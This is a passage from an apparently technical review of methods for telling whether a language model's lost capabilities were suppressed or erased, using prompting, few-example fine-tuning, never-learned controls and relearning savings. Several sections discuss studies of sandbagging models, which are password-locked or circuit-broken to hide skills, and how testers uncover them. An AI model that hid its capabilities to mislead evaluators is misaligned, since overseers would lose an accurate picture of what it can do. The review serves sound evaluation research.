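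Accuracy on a test of computer security rose from 1.0% to 17.8%, which Doshi and Stickland report as an increase of 1,750%, but random guessing would have given 25%. All these results are somewhat too high because they are for the best of the 42 prompts, and that prompt was chosen using the same questions it was scored on. Choosing the best prompt this way is unlikely to explain a rise of 28 points, however.

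Worked examples had much less effect in a later study, *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026), which tested five unlearning methods on each of two models, using biology questions. In eight of the ten cases, the scores with worked examples were between 24% and 29%, about what guessing gives. Both exceptions used the same unlearning method. One of them rose from 26.6% to 55.8%, against 65.9% for the original model. It gained most from examples of ordinary school and college biology, and least from examples taken from the test itself, which raised it only to 39.7%. If the examples had mainly been teaching the answers, one would expect those from the test to help most.

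Examples can also lower a score. One model in the same study scored 45.6% on the question alone and about 27% with examples. Jiang and colleagues found a similar effect after ordinary fine-tuning. A Llama 2 model originally scored about 58 on HellaSwag without examples and 59 with five. After training on a series of classification tasks, it scored 47.4 without examples and 24.2 with five. A tester who used only the five-example prompt would have concluded that the skill was gone, although the model still showed most of it without examples.

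Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, prove that this can happen in an extreme form. They study a simplified attention model that learns in pretraining to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt. They then fine-tune all its attention parameters to apply one particular rule, θ₀, with no examples. Afterwards its error without examples is σ², the unavoidable noise. With unlimited examples of the same rule, the error is

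$$\sigma^2 + \theta_0^{\top}\Sigma\,\theta_0$$

where Σ describes how the inputs vary. A model that always answered zero would have the same error, so the examples make a perfect model useless. Fine-tuning only one group of parameters, the value matrix, avoids nearly all of the damage. With 16 input variables, the excess error is then only 1/400 as large.

Alignment training may therefore weaken a model's ability to use examples while leaving the skill being tested intact. Researchers should run prompt tests both with and without examples and report both results.

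### How often prompts miss a skill that is there

Testers can check how well a prompt uncovers hidden skills by trying it on a model deliberately built with one. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Elicitation Game*, using models trained to show a skill only when the prompt contains a password. They made a more resistant version with circuit-breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal activity. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the skill in both kinds of model without the password. On a programming task, only fine-tuning brought it out in the circuit-broken models. This may be because a multiple-choice answer takes a single letter, while writing a program requires the model to keep using the skill throughout.

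*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports accuracy for models of both kinds, built from two versions of a Mistral model. It compares five worked examples with prefilling, in which the tester writes the start of the model's answer.

| Model | Five worked examples | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base version | 57.8% | 57.0% |
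| Password-locked, instruct version | 51.4% | 50.3% |
| Circuit-broken, base version | 26.8% | 60.8% |
| Circuit-broken, instruct version | 28.1% | 25.4% |

The circuit-broken base model scored only 26.8% with worked examples, but prefilling raised it to 60.8%. A tester who had tried only worked examples would have missed a skill that another simple prompt could recover. Neither prompt raised the circuit-broken instruct model's score much.

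These models may be harder to test than ordinary aligned ones because their developers trained them to hide the skill, so the miss rates don't measure how often prompts fail after normal alignment training. The rates do show that one kind of prompt isn't enough. Hofstätter and colleagues found signs that combining techniques works better, but they still recommend fine-tuning whenever the tester has the access to do it.

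### When the prompt teaches the skill

A successful prompt may have given the model new information instead of bringing out a capability it already had. Diamant and colleagues tried using one language model to write prompts for another, but dropped the method because some of the prompts stated the answer or hinted at it.

A prompt can also carry information about the answers in less obvious ways. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, trained a copy of a small Llama model on a biology test until it overfitted to the questions. They then used this copy and seven of the questions to search for a string of tokens to place before each question. The string raised the original model's accuracy on the whole test from 39.9% to 53.8%. The original model had never been through unlearning, so the gain could not have come from reversing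 it.

Feng and colleagues take the result as evidence that the string put new information into the model. This is plausible because 100 tokens can hold roughly as many bits as the answers to such a test. But the ordinary model already had some knowledge of biology, and the string may also have helped bring out that knowledge. A control with no knowledge of biology would have separated the two effects better.

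They also found that an optimized string can help more with one answer format than another. With such a string, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when the scorer compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, but only 26.3% when the model had to write the answer out. A tester who claims to have restored a skill should check that the model can use it in the format people need.

The main safeguard against mistaking teaching for recovery is to give the same prompt to a control model that never learned the capability. In the chemistry example, the best prompt raises the aligned model's score from 60% to 70%. The reference score is 80%, so the recovery fraction is 10/20, or 0.5. The same prompt raises the control's score from 30% to 34%, which suggests that the prompt teaches a little chemistry or exam technique.

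How much of the aligned model's gain is due to teaching depends on what the tester assumes:

- If the prompt teaches every model enough to gain 4 points, the other 6 points are recovery, and the recovery fraction falls to 0.3.
- If it corrects the same share of each model's wrong answers, the share is 4/70. The aligned model gets 40% of the questions wrong, so teaching accounts for about 2.3 points of its gain. The remaining 7.7 points give a recovery fraction of about 0.39.

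Under both assumptions, most of the gain is recovery. But the comparison requires a control that learns from prompts about as well as the aligned model does, because a control that can't use the prompt will make the teaching effect look too small.

The aligned model is still 8 points short of the 78% target. The tester can report that this prompt restored about half of the lost score, and should report the control's gain too. The rest of the capability may be gone, or it may still be present, as in the circuit-broken base model, where five worked examples failed to bring out the skill but a different prompt succeeded.

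## Testing recovery with a few fine-tuning examples

With the best prompt, the aligned chemistry model scored 70%. Fine-tuning on a few chemistry questions with their answers is a stronger test for the rest of the lost capability because it changes the weights. But the result is harder to interpret, because training on examples can also teach a model new skills. The two main safeguards are to score the model only on held-out items, whose answers it can't work out from the training examples, and to train the never-learned control on the same examples.

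### Running the test

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose correct examples, written in a form the model can easily imitate.
2. Split the items into a training set and a scoring set, so that nothing in the training set gives away an answer in the scoring set.
3. Train separate copies of the aligned model on increasing numbers of examples, such as 10, 30 and 100. Repeat each size with different examples, because one set of ten may happen to work unusually well.
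4. Plot the recovery fraction against the number of examples.
5. Train the never-learned control and the reference model on the same examples.

The tester also has to decide how many times to go through the examples and how large each gradient step should be. The tester needs to make these choices using questions that are not in the scoring set, for the same reason as with prompts.

The second step is the hardest because two different questions can depend on the same knowledge, so removing duplicate questions isn't enough. A model that trains on "Which gas do plants absorb?" has also learned part of the answer to "What do plants need for photosynthesis?"

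### Facts about invented people

Invented facts make a clean test because the researcher controls exactly what the model has learned, and one stranger's birthday doesn't reveal another's. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, generated 200,000 people with six attributes each: birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and the employer's city. They then trained a new model in three stages:

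- In pretraining, the model read short biographies of 100,000 of these people.
- In Task 0, it learned to answer questions about people from that group, such as "What is the birth date of Curtis Chase Emley?" This stage taught it how to answer, but no new facts.
- In Task 1, it learned to answer the same kinds of question about 20,000 people it had never met.

Accuracy on the Task 0 questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 gradient steps of Task 1. Zheng and colleagues thought it implausible that so little training had erased the facts. They took copies of the model from many points in its training, fine-tuned each on half of the Task 0 data, and tested it on the other half, which covered different people. Copies from the first 150 steps of Task 1 scored nearly 100%, and a copy from the end of Task 1, after 62,500 steps, still scored 96%.

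Guessing can't explain these scores. There were 100 possible majors and 200 possible birth cities, so a model that knew nothing about a person would rarely name either correctly. The recovery data also contained no information about the people in the scoring half, so the facts must have been in the weights throughout.

The paper's chart of the collapse and recovery mixes two measures. The collapse curve shows the probability the model gave to the first token of the correct answer, while the recovery curve shows the share of complete answers that were correct. The first token can be easy to guess, since 115 of the 300 universities have names beginning with "University of". Elsewhere in the paper, Zheng and colleagues report that about 11% of complete answers were correct after Task 1. Accuracy on complete answers therefore rose from about 11% to 96%, a recovery fraction of about 0.95.

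The researchers used half of Task 0, about 150,000 questions, to elicit the facts. One pass through these questions takes roughly 3,000 gradient steps at their fine-tuning batch size, 20 times as many as the collapse took. The experiment therefore shows that the facts survived, but not that a few examples would have been enough to bring them back.

The model forgot little in a variant with only 20 new people per task, and it forgot more as the researchers added people. They attribute the collapse to the first steps of Task 1 undoing the weight changes from Task 0, though Palit and colleagues still considered the cause unclear in 2026.

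Zheng and colleagues also give weaker evidence from safety training. Fine-tuning on ten examples cut a Llama 2 chat model's safety score from 100% to 0%, and training it on ten refusals brought the score back to about 99%. But refusing may be easy to teach from scratch, and the experiment didn't include a control model that had never learned to refuse.

### Defining spurious forgetting

Zheng and colleagues also offer a formal definition. Let M_A be a model trained on task A, and M_B the same model after further training on task B. The definition allows one more round of fine-tuning, on a dataset A′ that shares no knowledge with A or B, which produces M_A′. Forgetting is spurious if two conditions hold on the test for task A:

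$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(M_B(x),y)\big] \gg \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(M_A(x),y)\big]$$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(M_{A'}(x),y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(M_A(x),y)\big]$$

Here x is a question, y the correct answer, ℓ the loss on that question, and E the average over the test. The first line requires that task B made the model much worse at task A. The second requires that the extra fine-tuning fully restores the original performance. In the biography experiment, A′ is the half of the Task 0 data used for recovery, and A is the other half.

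Applied strictly, the definition would exclude the main result, because 96% does not equal nearly 100%. A target level or a recovery fraction handles such cases better. The definition also doesn't limit the size of A′. This does little harm when the facts are unrelated, since no number of other people's birthdays would teach the model a missing one. But for a skill such as chemistry, it is hard to find useful training questions that share no knowledge with the test. If the tester allows shared knowledge and still doesn't limit the size of A′, almost any loss will count as spurious.

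The paper sums up its hypothesis in an equation:

$$\text{Task Performance} = \text{Task Alignment} + \text{Underlying Knowledge}$$

"Task alignment" here means the ability to apply existing knowledge to a particular task, whether or not anyone has trained the model to be safe or helpful. Taken literally, the equation doesn't fit the experiment. Knowledge without task alignment gave a score of about 11%. Zheng and colleagues expect a model with task alignment but no knowledge to score close to zero. Adding those contributions gives nothing like 100%. A product fits better:

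$$\text{performance} \approx \text{task alignment} \times \text{knowledge}$$

with both factors between 0 and 1. If knowledge was 0.96 at the end of Task 1 and performance was 0.11, task alignment must have been about 0.11 as well. But nobody measured task alignment separately, so this calculation only restates the two scores.

Both versions treat knowledge as one quantity, although a model can partly retain a single fact. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), a model learned facts one after another. The researchers tracked the log-probability of a sentence stating each fact, which measures how likely the model is to produce that sentence. When training had repeated the same statement of each fact, the facts that the model could no longer use to answer any test question still kept about 69% of their original gain in log-probability. When the model failed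 a question, it often gave the newest fact instead.

The 69% is on a logarithmic scale, so it doesn't mean that 69% of the fact survived. Suppose learning a fact raised its log-probability by 10 (in natural logarithms), and 6.9 of that remained. The sentence stating the fact would be about 22 times less likely than just after the model learned it, but still about 1,000 times more likely than before. The model could relearn such a fact quickly even though it never gives the right answer.

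### Recovering some facts by training on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, applied a held-out test to unlearning. They start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model knows that the World Health Organization dates from 1948, and an unlearning method U is supposed to delete this. If the true year had been 1949, the weights after unlearning should look no different. Formally,

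$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big) = 0$$

where θ is the weights before unlearning, Y is the correct answer, treated as something that could have been otherwise, and I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model. Deeb and Roger instead try to recover the answers, because any success beyond guessing shows that the weights still held information about them.

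The researchers used sets of 785 facts that were as independent of one another as possible, such as the years of 20th-century events. After unlearning the whole set, they fine-tuned the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on the other 157. This fine-tuning should restore the model's answers about the 157 if unlearning had only suppressed answers to questions of this kind, but it shouldn't help if unlearning had erased the facts.

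Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, mainly on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and measured success by

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every unlearning method when unlearning did little damage to other knowledge, so most of what the methods seemed to have removed was still there.

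Unlike the recovery fraction, this rate doesn't subtract the score the model already had before retraining. The aligned chemistry model scores 60% against a reference of 80%, so its rate would be 75% before any retraining. Even a model that guessed among four options would have a rate of about 31%. A recovery rate of 88% therefore doesn't mean the model regained 88% of what it lost.

The reported scores may also be slightly high, because Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, checked the model after each of six passes through the data, and reported the best score on the same questions. If the original model's score was chosen the same way, much of this advantage cancels in the ratio.

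They also ran a control on facts the model had never learned, using randomly generated names and birth years. After training on four fifths of them, the model scored at most 31.2% on the rest, where guessing would give about 25%. It learned almost nothing about the remaining birth years from hundreds of training examples.

The invented birthdays also produced the main exception. When Deeb and Roger first taught them to the model by fine-tuning and then applied unlearning, two of the three methods left a recovery rate below 35%. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, that is close to the control's score, so these facts may have been gone. The third method still left a high recovery rate. This result comes from only one dataset, but it suggests that knowledge gained late in training may be easier to destroy than knowledge from pretraining.

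Deeb and Roger also tried their test on facts they knew were hidden. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% correctly. Then they froze those layers so the stored facts could not change, and trained the second half to stop giving some of the birthdays but keep giving others. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%. Retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%, about the same as the 82% on the birthdays the model was supposed to keep, so they had recovered nearly all the accuracy whose loss could be attributed to hiding.

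Deeb and Roger acknowledge that the test could still miss facts if a model hid each one separately, because unlocking one would not unlock the others.

### From separate facts to a general skill

A held-out test rules out reteaching only if the items are independent. Learning one person's birthday doesn't help a model answer questions about another's. But a model that had never learned arithmetic could learn to carry a digit from 47 + 85 and then do better on 68 + 57. Scoring it on new questions rules out memorized answers, but not a method it learned during fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger say their test has the same problem with programming.

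For a general skill, the test therefore relies mostly on comparison with the never-learned control. The table continues the invented chemistry example, with separate copies of each model trained on increasing numbers of questions.

| Training examples | Aligned model | Recovery fraction | Never-learned control | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0 | 30% | 80% |
| 10 | 66% | 0.30 | 32% | 80% |
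| 30 | 73% | 0.65 | 36% | 80% |
| 100 | 78% | 0.90 | 45% | 81% |
| 400 | 80% | 1.00 | 60% | 82% |
| 2,000 | 82% | 1.10 | 78% | 84% |

The aligned model reaches the target of 78% with 100 examples. The control needs 400 examples to reach 60%, where the aligned model started, and another 1,600 to reach 78%. The aligned model therefore needs about 6% as many examples as the control to go from 60% to 78%. This is well below the decision rule's limit of one fifth, so the missing chemistry ability was suppressed.

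The gains from 100 examples, 18 points for the aligned model and 15 for the control, are weak evidence that the examples taught both models much the same amount. Points are usually easier to gain at the bottom of the scale, and the control may have gained many of its 15 by learning the answer format and the most basic facts, which the aligned model already knew.

Counting from 60% assumes that the questions the aligned model forgot are about as hard as those the control still misses at that score. If alignment training removed only easy chemistry, 100 examples might be enough to teach it again. The tester can check this by scoring the control on only the forgotten questions. If 100 examples raise the control to 45% on those too, the forgotten questions are no easier for it than the rest. If they raise it to 78%, the examples have probably retaught the aligned model the material.

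The tester can also make the training and scoring questions less alike, for example by training on organic chemistry and scoring on electrochemistry. The model then learns less from the examples that helps with the scoring questions, but general methods still carry over, so the control remains necessary. This split may also miss a suppressed skill if training in one branch doesn't restore performance in the others.

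### When a few demonstrations are enough

Testers can also use password-locked models to find out how many examples they need. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a much weaker model whenever the password was missing. They then fine-tuned these models without the password and compared the resulting scores with the models' scores when given the password.

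On tasks with long answers, such as writing a program or solving a mathematics problem, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, it took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a long answer gives the model more information about the behaviour the tester wants, while a single answer letter gives little and is easy to memorize. So 100 examples may be more than enough for a programming test but too few for multiple-choice chemistry, even when the skill is intact.

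The researchers got the best results by training on the same few examples many times, so even one example could involve many gradient steps.

The quality of the demonstrations limited how far a model could recover. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models usually did better than Llama 7B but often stayed well below their score with the password. Adding more of these demonstrations didn't close the gap. A tester who had only weak demonstrations might conclude that part of the skill was gone, when the model had learned to copy the demonstrations' mistakes.

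Even correct demonstrations can have this problem. In one task, models had to explain what was wrong with a piece of code. Training on reference explanations left a large gap. The locked model had originally learned to imitate a strong model, and training on that model's answers nearly closed the gap, probably because the locked model could reproduce them more easily. For an aligned model, the equivalent is correct answers written by the reference model. These are easy to collect if the developer still has that model, but the control should be trained on the same answers, since they may also be easier to learn from.

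Training on one kind of problem often unlocked others. In mathematics, 512 demonstrations from a single area worked about as well as 512 drawn from all areas. On the multiple-choice exam, how well this worked depended on the subject. The effect also appeared when each area had its own password, and even between programming and mathematics. This supports splitting a skill by topic, as in the chemistry test, though a good result on one split doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

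The researchers fine-tuned locked models on answers from the weak model these had learned to imitate, and accuracy rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Such poor answers are unlikely to have taught the skill, so the small gains suggest that almost any change to the weights can weaken this kind of lock.

Suppression may be harder to reverse when it begins earlier in training. In a small experiment with simple number functions, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models needed two to four times as many examples to unlock to the same extent if they had learned the password from the start rather than by fine-tuning. Alignment training usually comes after pretraining, so in this respect it is more like learning the password by fine-tuning.

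Password locks may still make recovery look too easy. Greenblatt and colleagues had specially trained their models in the strong behaviour that the locks hid, so it may have been easier to recover than a skill that alignment training happens to suppress. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) adds that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning.

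Fine-tuning has worked less well on other locked models. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* reports that the better of two fine-tuning methods brought the password-locked instruct version of Mistral to an average of 21.5%, less than half the score from five worked examples in the prompt. Results also varied widely between runs. On the circuit-broken base version, however, fine-tuning reached 58.4%, more than twice the score from worked examples. A tester should therefore keep the best result from prompting, because fine-tuning may not recover everything a prompt can.

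### Which data brings the skill back

Examples of the missing skill are the data most likely to teach it anew, even though they are the obvious choice for a recovery test. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of data affects recovery. They put Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, through 100 rounds of unlearning on scientific abstracts and computer code, which lowered its accuracy on that material from 78.9% to zero. They then retrained it on three kinds of data: the forgotten texts, similar texts that the model was supposed to keep, and unrelated general text. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten texts after retraining, with the amount of data shown as a percentage of the size of the forgotten set.

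| Amount of data | Forgotten texts | Retained texts | Unrelated texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Training on the forgotten texts restored accuracy fastest, but those results are the hardest to interpret. At 100%, the model trained on the same texts the researchers scored it on, so it could just have learned them again. Training on unrelated texts was much slower, but it still restored accuracy to 65.7%, a recovery fraction of 0.83, even though those texts contained none of the forgotten material.

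Not all of the recovered accuracy comes from memory of the forgotten texts. In a run with slightly gentler settings, accuracy on the retained texts also fell, from 65.5% to 6.2%, so unlearning had damaged the model's general ability to process text. Fine-tuning on unrelated data may have repaired that ability, which would raise the score on any scientific abstract, including one the model had never read. A control model that had never seen the forgotten texts would show how high a model can score with general ability alone.

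The result also depended on the amount of data. With 10% as much unrelated text, the model would have appeared to have lost everything, but with 100% it recovered most of its score. Xu and colleagues also tried rewording the questions, adding five worked examples and using a known jailbreak. These prompts did no better than the smallest amounts of unrelated data, and accuracy never rose above 0.03%.

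For the chemistry model, the corresponding sources would be chemistry questions, questions from subjects that alignment training didn't affect, and ordinary text. If training on ordinary text restores the chemistry score, the skill was almost certainly suppressed, because the text contains no chemistry to learn. If only chemistry questions restore it, the conclusion depends on the control. If ordinary text doesn't restore it, the tester has learned little, since even a suppressed skill may need more closely related examples to recover.

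Xu and colleagues did find losses that were harder to reverse. One unlearning method, which changes only the most influential weights, lowered accuracy on the forgotten texts from 78.9% to 27.8%, and did much less damage to the retained material. Retraining on unrelated data raised accuracy on the forgotten texts only to 31.5%, a recovery fraction of 0.07. They call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible", but for this method they retrained only on retained or unrelated data, not on the forgotten texts. In their main experiments, retraining on as little as a tenth of the forgotten texts was enough to restore performance.

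After the most aggressive unlearning, which ran for 100 rounds at five times the learning rate used in the table, accuracy was zero, and retraining on the entire forgotten set raised it to only 2.1%. An undamaged model that had never seen those texts would probably have done far better with the same training. In a case like this, the recovery test can't distinguish lost knowledge from damage to the model's ability to learn.

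## Counting gradient steps against relearning from scratch

A tester can train the model until the skill returns and count the gradient steps, instead of fixing the number of examples and measuring how far the model recovers. The relearning savings are the share of steps saved compared with training a model that never had the skill.

Psychologists used this measure long before neural networks existed. For *Memory* (1885), the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorized lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and timed how long he took to relearn them. According to SuperMemo, a maker of learning software, he needed 58% less time after 20 minutes, 34% less after a day and 21% less after 31 days. Someone who can't recall any of the syllables may still relearn the list faster than they would learn a new one, so the time saved can reveal a memory that a recall test misses.

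Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, applied a related idea to neural networks. They gave each connection one weight that changed slowly and another that changed fast and then decayed. After the network had learned one set of associations and then a second set that blurred the first, rehearsing a few of the original associations restored the whole set. This resembles the held-out tests on language models, because unrehearsed associations also came back. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, used the savings measure itself and found that a network could quickly relearn material it seemed to have lost. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, credits the measure with helping to qualify the early reports of catastrophic forgetting.

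A model's savings in gradient steps are 1 minus the ratio of steps to relearn to steps to learn the first time, the same formula already given for the saving over a control. In the chemistry example, the aligned model went from 60% to 78% with 100 questions, and the never-learned control needed 1,600 to cover the same range. If each gradient step uses two questions and no question repeats, the aligned model takes 50 steps and the control takes 800, so the savings are 94%. But if the tester has to show the aligned model the same 100 questions ten times before it reaches 78%, it takes 500 steps, and the savings are only 38% in steps, though still 94% in examples.

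### What "from scratch" can mean

Ebbinghaus could time how long he took to learn a list the first time, but a tester can't count the steps a language model took to learn chemistry, because it learned chemistry during pretraining along with everything else. The tester needs a substitute for that count, and the savings depend heavily on which one. Suppose the missing chemistry is a set of separate facts, such as the melting points of particular compounds, and the aligned model relearns them in 50 steps. That number and the others in this table are invented.

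| Starting point for comparison | What it lacks | Steps needed | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Everything, including English | 200,000 | 99.98% |
| Checkpoint from early in pretraining | Chemistry and much else | 2,000 | 97.5% |
| Model pretrained on data without chemistry | Chemistry | 800 | 94% |
| Facts the aligned model has never seen | The compounds and their melting points | 100 | 50% |
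| Facts with matched exposure | Only the link between compound and melting point | 60 | 17% |

Random weights are nearly useless as a baseline, because a model starting from them must learn language before it can learn chemistry. Even if an aligned model had lost all its knowledge of chemistry and needed the full 800 steps to relearn it, it would show savings of 99.6%. Using an early checkpoint as the baseline causes the same problem to a lesser degree.

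A model pretrained on filtered data comes closest to the never-learned control that the chemistry test needs, but it doesn't show what kind of knowledge makes relearning faster. The aligned model may have forgotten a compound's melting point but still recognize its name, and this familiarity could help. Using unseen facts as the comparison doesn't remove that advantage, because their names are new too. Matched exposure removes it by training the model on the same names and the same answers without ever connecting them. The best comparison depends on the question. A researcher asking whether one particular fact survived has to exclude the effect of familiar names, but a developer who only wants the chemistry back doesn't, because anything that speeds up relearning is useful.

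Commercial models rarely come with any of these controls. A filtered-data model requires a second pretraining run and a way to find all the chemistry in the data. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes this as often infeasible at scale. Companies seldom publish early checkpoints, and outsiders may have no access to the weights. Most of the evidence therefore comes from small models that researchers trained for the purpose.

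### Skills that returned quickly

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) ran an early comparison of this kind in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They pretrained a small transformer on several tasks, including counting how often the letter "a" appears in a string. They then fine-tuned it for 10,000 steps to count "b" instead, before training it to count "a" again. The control model had learned to count "b" in pretraining and had never counted "a".

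The control took 4,500 steps to reach perfect accuracy, and only at the larger of two learning rates. Models that had already practised counting "b" in pretraining were counting "a" well again within 100 to 1,000 steps, saving very roughly 78% to 98% of the control's steps. Models with almost no such practice needed about 3,000 steps, a saving of about 33%. In some of the fine-tuning data, a string always contained one more "b" than "a", so a model could get the right answer by counting "a" and adding one. Jain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around an old skill and leaves the skill in place. They describe the revival as taking "only a few gradient steps", but it took hundreds, which is a small number only compared with the control's 4,500.

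They also tested models pretrained to write children's stories. They trained some of these models to stop writing plot twists, and then to write them again. The control was pretrained on data with no twists. The table gives the share of stories with a twist for one of the three removal methods, at two learning rates.

| Steps of training on twists | 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists removed, larger learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
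| Twists removed, smaller learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never-learned control | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

All three start at 12%, so the faster rise after removal isn't due to a head start. The individual percentages are imprecise, because each probably comes from only about 16 stories, given that almost all are multiples of one sixteenth. The pattern across methods is more convincing, because all six combinations of removal method and learning rate were ahead of the control after both 30 and 300 steps.

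### Matching the behaviour first

A model that has lost a skill and one that never had it usually differ in other ways before relearning starts. Lee and colleagues reduced this difference by training a model that had the skill to imitate one that had never learned it. In one experiment, where the skill was Korean, they trained a reference model with about 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a control with the same design, which they call an oracle, on English alone. They then trained the reference model on text in both languages to predict each next token with the same probabilities as the oracle, until their predictions hardly differed.

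A third model started from random weights and learned to imitate the oracle in the same way. All three now behaved almost identically, but only one had ever known Korean. The researchers trained each of them on Korean for 500 steps. The model that had once known it improved much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same rate. The same thing happened in a second experiment, where the missing skill was multiplication and division and the oracle could only add and subtract.

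The English-only oracle probably didn't learn more slowly mainly because it had seen half as much text as the reference model. The copy that started from random weights had trained on text in both languages while learning to imitate, and it was no faster than the oracle. And in the arithmetic experiment, the reference model and the oracle had the same number of pretraining steps. The paper shows learning curves instead of the number of steps to a target, so it doesn't give a savings percentage to compare with the others.

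Lee and colleagues also made models with intermediate amounts of damage. They took a model whose skill unlearning had suppressed and mixed its weights with random noise:

$$\theta_{\text{mixed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here N is the noise, β sets its size and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old weights to replace. The damaged model was then trained to behave like the suppressed one again. The higher α was, the more slowly the model relearned the missing skill. Relearning speed can therefore detect partial erasure as well as full erasure and mere suppression.

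A company could make the control it lacks in the same way, by training a new model from random weights to imitate its aligned model. The copy would start with the same 60% in chemistry, but it should not inherit much of the chemistry that the aligned model never shows. The tester could then compare how many steps the two models need to reach 78%. This would still take a large training run, and nobody in this study tried it on a loss caused by alignment training. The copy may also inherit some of the hidden skill if the original still shows traces of it. When one unlearning method had removed arithmetic less cleanly than the others, copying the model slowed relearning less.

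### Savings for a single fact

Zhou asked whether savings come from the lost fact itself or from familiarity with everything around it. The experiment used 576 invented facts, such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium", and the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. There were six types of fact, each with eight possible answers. Zhou excluded any candidate fact whose correct answer the model already ranked first, then gave the facts different histories:

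- Learned: the model trained on the correct fact, and on an unrelated registry code for Myrorak.
- Control: the model saw Myrorak with its registry code, and saw "zoridium" as the element of a different invented name, but never saw the two together.
- Wrong: the model learned that Myrorak's element is "queltrium", along with the registry code.
- Fresh: the model saw nothing about the fact before relearning. These facts came from a separate set of 192.

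Each fact in the first three groups took every role across different training runs, so differences in difficulty cancel out. All the runs then had the same further fine-tuning on about 3,000 new facts, with no reminders of the old ones. Zhou used 384 of the 576 facts to settle the procedure and kept the other 192 for the final comparison.

After 100 steps of this further training, the Learned facts had lost most of their advantage. Zhou then trained a separate copy of the model on each fact, using two sentences that stated it, and tested the copy with differently worded prompts. The score was the log-odds of the correct answer:

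$$L = \log\frac{\tilde p}{1-\tilde p}$$

where p̃ is the probability of the correct answer as a share of the total for all eight possible answers. A guess among eight has a log-odds of about −1.95, and an answer with a 50% share has a log-odds of 0. Counting only the eight possible answers stops the model from improving its score just by learning what kind of answer to give. Zhou measured how much L had risen after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps, averaged the five gains, and subtracted the Control average from the Learned average for the same fact.

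The mean difference was 0.177 nats (natural-log units), which multiplies the odds by about 1.19. If relearning raised a Control fact to a 50% share, a Learned fact from the same starting point would reach about 54%. The three training runs with different random seeds gave differences of 0.160, 0.209 and 0.162, and all three 95% intervals excluded zero.

The Wrong group tests another explanation, that the model had simply practised answering questions about Myrorak's element. If practice with any answer helped, the model should have relearned the Wrong facts faster than the Control facts, but it didn't (the mean difference was −0.002 nats). This doesn't fully rule out a benefit from practice, because having learned "queltrium" may also have interfered with learning "zoridium", and the two effects could cancel.

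The larger problem is that the Learned facts were only partly forgotten. When relearning began, they were still 0.38 to 0.43 nats ahead of the Control facts, more than twice the savings. To adjust for this head start, Zhou plotted each fact's savings against its remaining head start and estimated what the savings would be with none. Zhou also compared Learned and Control facts that started from similar scores, which gave savings of 0.222 to 0.264 nats. Both estimates were positive for every seed, and the second was larger than the unadjusted result. But both methods need enough facts with similar starting scores in the two groups, and they can correct only for differences that Zhou measured.

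Zhou also converted the result into gradient steps. Raising the correct answer to a 90% share took a median of 3.7 to 4.0 steps for Fresh facts, and Learned facts got there about 0.69 steps sooner than Control facts. Dividing 0.69 by the Fresh figure gives savings of about 18%, but this mixes two controls, because the 0.69 is measured against Control facts. If Control facts took three steps, the savings would be 23%. The percentage also includes the benefit of the head start, which the log-odds measure subtracts. The experiment tested the model after two and four steps but not after three, so a saving of less than one step depends on interpolation. For one of the three seeds, the interval for the savings ran from −3% to 44%.

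The 0.177 nats figure is therefore better supported, and the 18% is a rough guide to what it means in practice. Both come from tests on one fairly small model, using invented facts and ordinary fine-tuning.

### A forgotten language

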